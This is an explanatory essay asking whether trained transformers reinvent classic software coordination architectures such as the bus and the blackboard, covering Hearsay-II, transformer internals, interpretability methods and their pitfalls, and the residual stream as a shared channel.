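# Do trained neural networks reinvent classic software coordination architectures?

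## Software coordination patterns and the parts of a transformer

The parts of a large computer program have to exchange information and divide the work, and the way they are arranged to do this is the program's coordination architecture. Over several decades, programmers have settled on a handful of named architectures, including the bus, the blackboard, the publish-and-subscribe hub, the dispatcher, and the module with a fixed interface. A neural network is also a program, but its designers specify only a general layout, and an automatic training procedure then sets its millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Because nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows, nobody knows beforehand how its parts will divide the work, or whether it will have parts in any useful sense.

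Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, have begun to find arrangements that a programmer would recognise. The most prominent report is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. It describes a small set of internal representations that many parts of the network write to and read from. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which specialised brain processes run mostly in isolation and share results by posting them to a common workspace. Artificial intelligence researchers had built very similar software in the 1970s.

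If training tends to find the designs that engineers found, someone could guess the layout of a network before examining it. At present researchers work out a network's organisation after training, usually one model at a time. An auditor who could count on a shared workspace would know where to look in a model that nobody had studied yet. But if the resemblance were loose, or supplied by the observer, the auditor would look in the wrong place. The Anthropic researchers argue that a common format is useful because the network can write an intermediate result once and many later processes can read it. But they also note that neuroscientists associate the brain's workspace with recurrent loops that have no direct counterpart in a language model, and they do not claim that Claude reproduces the full architecture of the theory.

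To get anywhere with this, the names need definitions that a system can fail.

### Five patterns and what rules them out

Garlan and Shaw (1994), in *An Introduction to Software Architecture*, define an architectural style as a vocabulary of components and connectors plus a set of constraints on how they may combine. The constraints are the most informative part of the definition, because almost any system has parts that send each other something and can be drawn as boxes and arrows.

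A **bus** is a shared channel that every component can write to and read from. According to Enterprise Integration Patterns, a catalogue of designs for connecting business software, a message bus needs common infrastructure to carry the messages, a common data model and a common set of commands. Whatever one component writes must therefore be in a form that the others can use. When a sales application puts a purchase order on the bus, the warehouse and billing applications can both read it without a separate connection to sales. A system is not a bus if some component can reach another only through a particular neighbour. This rules out the pipelines that Garlan and Shaw describe, because each stage transforms the output of the one before it, and the fifth stage gets nothing from the first except what the second, third and fourth have left in.

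A **blackboard** is a shared store where specialist programs post partial results, with some rule that decides which specialist acts next. H. Penny Nii of Stanford, quoted in *Design and Analysis Tools for Concurrent Blackboard Systems*, pictured a group of agents standing around a real blackboard, reading what is on it and adding their conclusions. Garlan and Shaw distinguish a blackboard from an ordinary database by what starts a process, which is the current contents of the store in a blackboard system and incoming requests in a database. Practitioners who met in Seattle in 1987 to agree on criteria required a blackboard database, a set of knowledge sources (the specialists) and a mechanism that uses knowledge to select the next one, according to *The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems* (Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1989). They expected the details of control to vary from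 system to system. A system that runs the same specialists in the same sequence whatever the store contains therefore has shared memory but is not a blackboard system.

A **hub** is a component or format through which messages between many senders and many receivers pass. Its best-studied form is publish and subscribe, in which receivers register an interest in some kind of event, senders announce events to a central service, and the service delivers each event to every receiver that registered for it. *The Many Faces of Publish/Subscribe* (Eugster, Felber and colleagues, 2003) reduces the idea to three kinds of independence between sender and receiver: neither holds a reference to the other, they need not be active at the same time, and neither has to stop and wait while the message travels. Of the eight communication schemes the paper compares, only publish and subscribe has all three.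 In an ordinary remote procedure call, one program calls a function on another machine and waits for the answer, so the caller needs a reference to the other program and both must be active at the same time. A hub can be identified by checking whether the sender keeps a list of its receivers. If it does, the messages go point to point and there is no hub, however many receivers there are.

The literature doesn't distinguish sharply between a hub and a bus; Eugster and colleagues call their event service a software bus. A workable distinction is that a bus makes everything available to every component, while a hub with subscriptions delivers to those that have registered. Garlan and Shaw concede that styles can overlap, and recommend identifying a style by its central examples.

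A **dispatcher** takes messages from a channel and hands each one to a single performer, which processes it. Enterprise Integration Patterns calls this pattern *Message Dispatcher*. A support desk works this way when it routes billing complaints to one team and broken logins to another. Dispatch requires several performers and something that chooses among them separately for each input. If every performer processes every input, there is no dispatch, even if most of the performers contribute little to the result. This case is easy to mistake for dispatch when one looks only at outputs.

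A **module** is a part that does one job and deals with the rest of the system through a narrow interface. The standard account, *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972), divides a small indexing program in two ways. The program reads lines of text, produces every circular shift of each line (by repeatedly moving the first word to the end) and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. The first division follows the flowchart, with separate modules for input, shifting, alphabetising and output. These modules all read the same tables in memory, so they all depend on how the tables store characters. The second division gives storage to one module, and the others access the text only by calling functions such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character c of word w in line r.

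If the programmer stops packing characters four to a machine word, every module has to change under the first decomposition, but only the storage module has to change under the second. The test is therefore to change a part's internals, keep its interface the same, and see whether anything else breaks. If something does, the part is not a module in Parnas's sense, even if it has its own file and name.

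Parnas also observes that the two versions of the program could be identical after assembly into machine code. The versions differ in how the programmers divided the work and in what they would have to rewrite later, and the running program need not show this. That is a problem for anyone looking for modules in a trained network, because the network comes only as a running program, with no source code in which someone has marked the boundaries.

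### Hearsay-II

The original blackboard system was Hearsay-II, a speech recogniser that researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University built in the 1970s. Users asked it spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) reports that the system interpreted 90 percent of test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of about a thousand words.

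Speech is hard to decode in one pass because every stage is uncertain. If one stretch of sound may be "till" or "tell" and the next may be "brings" or "rings", there are already four combinations. Hearsay-II kept many competing hypotheses and let independent programs, called knowledge sources, work on them. Each knowledge source had a condition part, which specified when it could contribute, and an action part, which made the contribution. One turned sound segments into syllables, another turned syllables into words, and another predicted which words the grammar allowed next to a phrase. They all worked by adding or changing hypotheses on the blackboard, and never called one another. The blackboard's levels ran from segments up through syllables, words and word sequences to phrases. Each hypothesis had a label, a start and end time, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100.

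Far more actions were possible than the computer could carry out, so a scheduler chose among them. When a knowledge source's condition was satisfied, it produced a short description of which hypotheses had triggered it and what it would probably add. The scheduler used these descriptions and the state of the best hypotheses so far to calculate a priority for every waiting action, then ran the action with the highest priority. A monitor then checked what had changed on the blackboard and queued any knowledge source whose condition the change might satisfy, and the cycle started again. The scheduler contained no code for particular knowledge sources, so the researchers could add or replace one without rewriting the scheduler.

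Erman and colleagues trace one recording through 39 steps. The sentence is "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" and it lasts 2.25 seconds. By the fifth step the word-finding program has posted 90 words, of which four are right (ARE, BY, AND, FELDMAN) and 86 are wrong. The sixth step joins some of them into longer islands:

| Island | Rating | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| ARE, at the start of the sentence | 97 | yes |
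| AND FELDMAN, at the end | 90 | yes |
| EIGHT | 85 | no |
| SHAW AND MARVIN | 75 | no |

The scheduler first picks the best-rated island, ARE. The grammar allows 292 words after it, and the acoustic check rejects 277 of those. The best-rated of the remaining 15 is REDDY, which is wrong but has a rating of 85. The correct word, ANY, gets 65. A system that always followed its best next word would now continue from the wrong word. The scheduler instead moves to the other end of the sentence, where extending AND FELDMAN backwards yields FEIGENBAUM with a rating of 80. That is lower than REDDY's 85, but the priority calculation also counts length, and FEIGENBAUM covers about three times as much of the recording. So the scheduler stays at that end. It tries BY, ABOUT, CITE and NOT in front of the name, and BY gets the best rating.

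At step 25 the program that joins words to phrases puts ANY in front of BY FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN. ANY is also the last word of ARE ANY, a phrase that had been on the blackboard since step 13, so the program merges the two into a complete sentence. Several dozen weaker hypotheses then drop out. The search continues for about ten more steps on rivals such as ARE REDDY CITED BY, finds nothing better, and stops. The blackboard's contents and the scheduler's arithmetic determined the order of work, which no part of the system had planned, and a different recording would have led to a different order.

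Other teams in the same research programme used other designs for the same problem. HWIM, from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, had similar specialists, but a control module called them directly, and they passed results in formats made for particular pairs of programs. Carnegie-Mellon's own HARPY went furthest from the blackboard. For the same vocabulary and grammar as Hearsay-II, it compiled the grammar and pronunciations into a single network of 15,000 nodes, which took 13 hours of computing, and then searched that network for the path that best matched the sound. Once HARPY was running, grammar and pronunciation were no longer separate active components. Recognising these sentences clearly did not require a blackboard, and knowing what task a neural network has learned should likewise not be enough to tell us which architecture it uses.

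Even Hearsay-II has more than one correct description. Garlan and Shaw show that it also fits the definition of an interpreter, a program that executes another program. In that description, the blackboard is the state of the computation, the knowledge sources are roughly the code, and the scheduler and monitor are part of the engine that executes it. Computers of the day could not trigger programs by conditions directly, so the engineers had to build a layer that did. The two descriptions group the same code differently. If a system whose builders wrote down what they intended can have two correct descriptions, we should expect this to happen more often with a trained network.

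### Tokens, streams, heads and layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "unworkable" might become "un", "work" and "able". At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

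At each token position, the model maintains a vector called the residual stream, typically a list of several thousand numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to, where writing means adding to what is already there. In the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the vector at "of" encodes little more than the word "of" at the first layer. By the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix gives a score for every possible next token, and those scores have to favour "Paris". The layers in between use two kinds of component to get the relevant information to that position.

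Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position, called the query, the key and the value. To calculate how much the position above "of" receives from the position above "Tower", the head multiplies the query at "of" by the key at "Tower", entry by entry, and adds up the products. It computes a score this way for every earlier position and for "of" itself, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. If there were only two positions, with scores of 2 and 0, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The head mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream above "of". A layer contains many heads working in parallel, each with its own matrices, so one may copy information from the subject of the sentence while another copies it from the previous word.

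An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes the vector at each position independently. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. The nonlinear function lets a neuron respond to combinations of signals. Suppose a neuron adds a signal for "Eiffel" to a signal for "Tower", each worth 1 when present, subtracts 1.5, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for either word alone and 0.5 for both, and the second matrix can use that 0.5 to shift the vector towards "Paris".

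The designers choose the number of layers, the number of heads and the length of the vectors, and they make every component add its output to the same stream. Some also use mixture of experts, which replaces the single MLP layer with several alternatives and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The weights, which are the numbers in the matrices, start out random and are set by gradient descent. The training program runs the model on a piece of text and computes a penalty for each next-token prediction, equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3, and 0.5 gives 0.69. The program then uses calculus to work out, for all the weights at once, whether a slight increase in each would raise or lower the penalty, and it nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over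 an enormous quantity of text. Later stages of training, which turn the model into an assistant, use other scores but adjust the weights in much the same way. The prediction penalty contains no term for buses, blackboards or modules, so if such an arrangement appears beyond what the designers specified, it appears because it lowered the penalty or as a side effect of something that did.

### Tools for looking inside

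Researchers can inspect all of the weights, but the weights are nearly unreadable. They learn more from the activations, the vectors the network produces while it runs on a particular text. A common working assumption is that a concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and that how far the activation extends along that direction shows how strongly the concept is present. The Anthropic paper lists features that researchers have found as directions, including the part of speech of the current word, the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation, and the awareness of being in an evaluation.

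**Superposition.** A network can store more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works well as long as few features are active together. For example, three features can share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5, which a nonlinear step can set to zero. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the reading along each of their directions is only 0.5.

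**Sparse autoencoders.** Because of superposition, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers can separate these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, perhaps fifty out of a hundred thousand. One dictionary entry might be active only on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and the researcher would label it accordingly. The entries depend partly on the researcher's choices, such as dictionary size. A larger dictionary may split "bridge" into suspension bridges and railway bridges.

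Researchers use **ablation** to test whether a network needs a component or direction. They remove it, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measure what the model can no longer do. If removing one attention head lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.1, the prediction depended on that head. A small drop is harder to interpret, because another head may take over the missing head's work.

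In **activation patching**, researchers replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another to see how the output changes. They might run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and on "The Colosseum is in the city of", then copy the vector above "Colosseum" at some middle layer into the first run, at the position of "Tower". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that vector carried the information about which landmark it was, and the later layers used it. If the answer stays "Paris", the information may already have moved to another position by that layer, so researchers usually repeat the swap across many layers and positions to see where it has an effect.

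## What would count as reinventing an architecture

Ablation and activation patching can show that part of a network matters for an answer. Showing that training reinvented the bus or the blackboard requires much more evidence, because a network can match an engineer's design for several reasons, some unrelated to what training tends to find.

### Four sources of a match

A match is **built in** if the architecture forces it. Every layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so even a transformer with random weights has something like a bus. A match is **induced** if the training set-up encourages it, for example because the data allow only one workable solution. It is **learned** if training produces it although other arrangements would have worked. It is **read in** if the analyst supplies it, and a quite different description would fit the network just as well.

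The difference between induced and learned matches is a matter of degree, because every training set-up favours some outcomes over others. An induced match can also recur in future systems if people keep training them the same way.

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, trained small language models that make these differences concrete. Each model has separate modules that communicate through a workspace, which broadcasts one message to all of them. In the main design, one module reads records of who holds each object and another reads records of where each person is. The network needs both sets of records to answer "Where is the football?" The sending module can pass on the holder's name for the receiving module to look up in its own records, which He and Wu call recombination. If the sender has access to both sets of records, it can also work out the place itself and send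 that for the receiver to forward, which they call relay. Both methods give the same answer, and both fail if the workspace is cut.

To tell the two apart, He and Wu swapped in a message from a different input. Originally, Jeff was holding the football in the room and Bill was at the hospital. The swapped message came from records in which Bill was holding it in the kitchen. After the swap, a receiver would output "room" if it ignored the message, "kitchen" if it relayed the message, and "hospital" if it recombined the message with the original records. The four main models produced the recombined answer in 97 percent of cases.

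The architecture of these models includes a workspace but doesn't fix how they use it. He and Wu trained two models with the same architecture, in which the sender could read everything, scrambling the receiver's records for one of them. Only the sender in that model could then compute the answer, and the model relayed in 511 of 512 cases, so the scrambling induced its relaying. The other model could have relayed but recombined in all 512 cases, which comes much closer to learned behavior. In another design, one module read all the records and the output could draw on the workspace directly. A diagram of that network would show a global workspace, but the modules hardly used the broadcast. When He and Wu zeroed everything the modules received from it, 2,017 of 2,048 answers stayed correct.

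### The argument for reinvention

Laid out in full, the argument that a trained network has reinvented an architecture needs four premises:

1. Somebody defined the pattern before examining the network, precisely enough that the network could have failed to fit.
2. The architecture allowed the network to do its task in other ways.
3. Interventions show that the structure does the work that the definition requires.
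4. The same analysis does not find the structure in controls, such as networks with random weights.

If all four premises hold, the most likely explanation for the match is that training found the pattern. The argument is no stronger than the weakest premise, and each can fail in a different way.

An analyst who chooses the pattern after examining the network can pick from five overlapping definitions and loosen the closest one until it fits. A match found this way mostly reflects the analyst's choice of terms. Even Hearsay-II fits two of the classic styles, so it would be surprising if a large network fitted none.

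If the network's architecture allows only one arrangement, the match is real, but training did not produce it. Knowing about the match can still be useful. For example, an auditor can count on every standard transformer having a residual stream, but learns this from the code rather than from interpretability research.

Interventions are necessary because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its behavior. The choice of intervention also matters. Ablation gave the same result for He and Wu's relaying and recombining models, and so did an ordinary patch in which the relayed and recombined answers happened to be the same word. Ablation can also miss a structure that is in use. He and Wu gave two further models a second route between modules and trained them so that either route was enough. With the workspace zeroed, these models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers, but swapping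 a message changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined place, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of matched size.

Without controls, a method that finds structure everywhere appears to work. Several groups have measured how serious this problem is in practice.

### How easily an analyst can find structure

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards of interpretability single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A program can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can work out "at least one" and "both", and answer yes if only the first is true. Or it can work out "A without B" and "B without A", and answer yes if either is true. The network was small enough that the researchers could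 list every candidate explanation.

They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network that reproduce XOR with everything else removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. Then they assigned logic gates to the neurons of each circuit in every way consistent with the activations. This gave an average of 535.8 assignments per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network where swapping activations had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

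Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one such match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

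These counts overstate the problem for questions about architecture. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation, but someone who wants to know whether a network contains a dispatcher may not care which neurons it occupies. It still matters that two different algorithms both passed, because to claim reinvention is to claim that the network has one design and lacks another. The paper also discusses the pragmatic view that several explanations can coexist as long as each helps people predict or control the network, but that isn't enough to support a claim of reinvention.

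Redundancy is one cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal case, in which a network copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either contains 1. Anyone who deletes one place finds that the other is sufficient. Preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help, because "only A" and "only B" are the same size. A better experiment is to set the input to 0 and force A to 1. The network then outputs 1, but "only B" predicts 0, so "only B" is wrong. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out "only A".

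The paper takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis appeared to show that parts of the salmon's brain predicted the emotional content, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the model's activations, could tell positive from negative film reviews with some success.

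They then compared the trained BERT with 100 randomly re-initialised copies. Probes on the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. A third test examined how a small Pythia model represents the latitude and longitude of places. The word vectors that enter the network accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in coordinates. Layers with random weights lowered that to 38 percent, and the trained layers raised it slightly. So the trained layers added some geographic information, but most of it was already in the word vectors.

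### When the map does the computing

Probes show only what information can be read from an activation, so researchers use causal tests to find out what the network does with it. The most developed tests are based on causal abstraction, a theory that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends partly as a guard against just-so stories. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables. For the task "are the first two items alike in the same way as the last two?", the variables could be "first pair equal" and "second pair equal". The researcher then fits an alignment map, which expresses the network's activations in new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable. Next, the researcher swaps a variable's coordinates between two inputs and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would. The share of swaps that pass this check is called the interchange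 intervention accuracy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, so this test can't show which algorithm the network uses. The theorem assumes a countable set of inputs, enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, activations that never lose information about the input, and, for each possible answer, an activation at every layer that would produce it. The last two assumptions explain why the test fails. If the activation still determines the input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's variables itself, even if the network never computes them, and then choose an activation that leads to the required answer.

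This also happens in practice. On the pairs task, a flexible map reached over 80 percent accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50. Sutter and colleagues then tested language models from the Pythia series, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the answer. It matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It also matched, less accurately, the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

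The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object runs almost any program if one may pair physical states with program states freely. David Chalmers replied that the object must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror the program's. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop that reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, and make explicit that whether a system implements a program depends on which translations one allows. In the pairs task, earlier work had found no set of neurons that matched the variables directly, but a rotation of the activation space was enough to reveal them, and a rotation can do little of the computation itself.

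The data from the theorem's paper support this reply. Pythia's 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the names task at about step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer nonlinear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, whereas linear maps roughly followed the model's ability and came close to a perfect match only at the end. The nonlinear maps also failed when the researchers fitted them on one set of names and tested them on another, although they had passed ordinary tests on unseen sentences. A held-out test therefore has to differ in kind from the fitting data. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear maps but admit that they cannot formally justify this. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did, which suggests that even the linear maps had learned some of the task themselves.

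*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead by joining two unrelated directions. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for the gender of the subject, −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and one for the number of the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above. "The man next to the counter" sits at (−3, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" at (3, −1), and the model continues both with "is". Now suppose the map treats the sum of the coordinates as a single variable, and we copy its value from the second sentence into the first. The sum rises from −4 to 2, and the map spreads the increase evenly across both coordinates, which gives (0, 2). The model now continues the first sentence with "are". Gender therefore appears to control the verb, although the model never uses gender for that purpose. The researchers found such features in real language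 models, both in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition.

Restricting the map therefore removes most, but not all, of the freedom to read a structure into the network. Claims about modules face a further problem because they are partly claims about where things are in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under intervention does not establish where in the network each variable is.

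### Transformers with a known program

Researchers can check their interpretability tools on networks whose workings they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks. Each variable has its own directions in the residual stream. A tool that reports a different mechanism for this network is wrong.

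Real networks are much messier, and Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum bar. He and Wu tested their message swap the same way, on small networks they had designed either to relay or to recombine. The result was correct in all 4,096 cases.

Tracr also gave early evidence that training can change how a network carries out a program while barely affecting its accuracy. The researchers compressed its compiled networks into fewer dimensions by training a single matrix, with all other weights frozen and a penalty for departing from the original outputs at each layer. The "x" counter went from 14 dimensions to 6 with no real loss. A program that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. The original marks each number's target position by switching on one of several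 dimensions, while the compressed version seems to encode it as the size of the value in a single dimension.

Gradient descent changed the encoding even under direct pressure to copy the design. Whether the sorter still has the same architecture depends on what the definition specifies. It still appears to work out a position for each number and then move the number there. That would be a match if the pattern were defined by those two steps, but a definition that also included the format of the messages, as the definition of a bus does, would require another check.

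### A checklist for claimed matches

1. What result would have shown that the network lacks the pattern, and did the researchers settle this before they looked? If nothing could have shown it, the match is probably read in.
2. Could the same architecture, with different weights, have done the task without the pattern? If not, the match is built in.
3. Did the data or the training objective leave other workable solutions? If they left few, call the match induced.
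4. Did an intervention produce the specific change that the pattern predicts, in a case where rival accounts predict something else?
5. How much did the analysis itself have to learn, and does the result survive on inputs of a new kind?
6. Does the same analysis find clearly less in random or partly trained networks? Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the usual 5 percent level, and if none of them scores as high as the trained one, the p-value is 1/21.
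7. Did anyone try to fit a competing design to the same network, and did it fit worse?

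## The residual stream as a shared bus

Of the five patterns, the bus is the most obvious match for a transformer, because the transformer's designers wrote a shared channel into the code. The comparison goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which proposed treating the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it.

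### The update rule and virtual weights

Write xₙ for the stream vector that enters layer n at one token position, and fₙ for whatever layer n computes. The update rule is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + fₙ(xₙ)

Applying the rule three times gives the input to layer 4:

x₄ = x₁ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃)

Here x₁ is the vector for the token itself. Layer 4 receives the output of layer 1 directly, regardless of what layers 2 and 3 added, so the transformer is not a pipeline.

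The residual stream is a restricted bus. Information moves only towards later layers until the model produces a token and starts again, so layer 4 cannot read what layer 10 wrote during the same pass. Each token position also has its own stream, and only attention heads link these streams.

A layer writes by multiplying its internal result, a, by an output matrix, and a later layer reads by multiplying the stream by an input matrix. Call these W_out and W_in. If layer 1 is the writer and layer 4 the reader, the first thing layer 4 computes is

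W_in x₄ = W_in x₁ + (W_in W_out) a + the terms from layers 2 and 3

The product W_in W_out acts like a direct connection between the two layers, although the code doesn't contain one. Elhage and colleagues call the product's entries virtual weights. Any earlier layer has virtual weights to any later one, and an attention head has three sets of them because it reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values. The formula leaves out normalisation, which in most transformers rescales the vector to a standard size before each layer reads it.

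### Two writers and one reader

In a simple example, the stream holds only two numbers and starts at (0, 0). Writer A writes its result, 3, along the direction (1, 0), and writer B writes its result, 2, along (0, 1), so the stream now holds (3, 2). A later reader recovers A's result by multiplying the stream by (1, 0), entry by entry, and adding up the products, which gives 3. The virtual weight from A to this reader is 1, and the one from B is 0.

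If B instead writes along (0.6, 0.8), it adds (1.2, 1.6), the stream holds (4.2, 1.6), and the reader gets 4.2. The extra 1.2 is interference, equal to B's result times a virtual weight of 0.6. Training could remove it by changing the reader's direction to (1, −0.75), which gives 4.2 − 1.2 = 3 again.

This repair stops working once there are more writers than dimensions. If writer C adds a result of 1 along (0, 1), the adjusted reader picks up −0.75 from it, and no direction in the plane cancels both B and C while still picking up A. Some interference is then unavoidable, as with any superposition.

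### A crowded channel

Real transformers have far more components writing to the residual stream than the stream has dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four neurons for every dimension. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to one, and they pass information through the stream to about as many neurons in later layers.

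Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless another layer cancels it, so components that erase information would be useful when the stream is crowded. The same researchers found tentative evidence of such components. Some neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read, so a neuron that reads 3 along some direction would add roughly −3 along it and bring the total back to about zero. Some attention heads attend mainly to their own position and write back the negative of what they read there. But these components might delete information only under certain conditions, which would be a more specific function than freeing space, and the paper's evidence does not settle which they do.

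The harm from crowding is easier to measure. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-number stream and no normalisation. They expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, covering every connection between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. The researchers see no reason for it to be large if training could set each virtual weight separately. It is large because all these connections share the same 256 numbers.

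The bad connection does little harm because other paths outweigh it. The team ranked the virtual weights by how much they changed the output and removed the bottom 70 percent, which raised the prediction penalty by only 0.01. The weights with the strongest effects were overwhelmingly helpful. But a virtual weight's size was a poor guide to its effect, so someone who inferred the model's wiring from the weights alone would see strong connections that do nothing useful.

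### What the designers supplied and what training added

The designers of a transformer supply the infrastructure of a bus, but not its common data model or commands. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads or writes it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The architecture therefore gives no meaning to any individual number in the vector, and training determines where each component writes and in what format.

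Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how much training adds. Using only the weights, Wang scored every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For two neurons, the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. It is 1 if the directions lie on the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random directions, the average squared score is exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, which provides a chance level for each pair.

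In untrained models, only 2 to 3 percent of pairs of attention heads were more than two standard deviations above or below chance, compared with 70 to 89 percent in trained models. Wang also counted 140,927 pairs of neurons with a score of at least 0.2 in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI with a 768-number stream, where chance predicts 14. Training therefore creates the pattern of connections on the built-in channel. This pattern distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which many interpretability results fail to do.

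Many departures from chance were towards zero, meaning the writer's directions were closer to perpendicular to the reader's than random ones would be. Wang followed two Pythia models through training and found that strong alignment appeared within the first thousand steps, while greater-than-chance separation appeared only between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and kept growing. A plausible explanation is that training first establishes useful connections and then moves other writers out of their way, like moving B back to (0, 1) in the example.

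Heads in the first two layers of GPT-2 small mostly write in directions that many later heads read, as one would expect of components sharing a bus. But the map shows only which connections the weights permit, not which ones the model uses on a given text. To check one part of the map, Wang froze the outputs of a group of 30 heads that are closely connected on it. This reduced the model's ability to copy from earlier in its input by 94.7 percent, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for random groups of the same size in the same layers. Freezing only the five heads in the group that were already known for copying reduced it by 60.8 percent.

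### Narrow channels between heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied what such a connection carries in one circuit in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the heads that matter for this task. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid, and a mover head copies the other name to the output.

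The alignment score for whole heads was too noisy to identify pairs of heads known to cooperate. Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts, to divide each head into 64 components that each read from one direction and write to one direction. In one inhibition head, one component matched the mover head far better than the other 63, scoring about five standard deviations above the average. Deleting an inhibition head's best-matching component usually weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 percent.

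That direction carries a name's position in the sentence rather than the name itself. When the researchers set an inhibition head's output to a point on one side of the line, the mover head avoided the first name in the sentence, whatever the names were. When they set it to a point on the other side, the mover head avoided the second. Swapping these signals between sentences removed an average of 97.5 percent of the model's preference for the right name, but made the model choose the other name in only 35 percent of cases. These directions therefore probably carry most of the signal, though not all of it.

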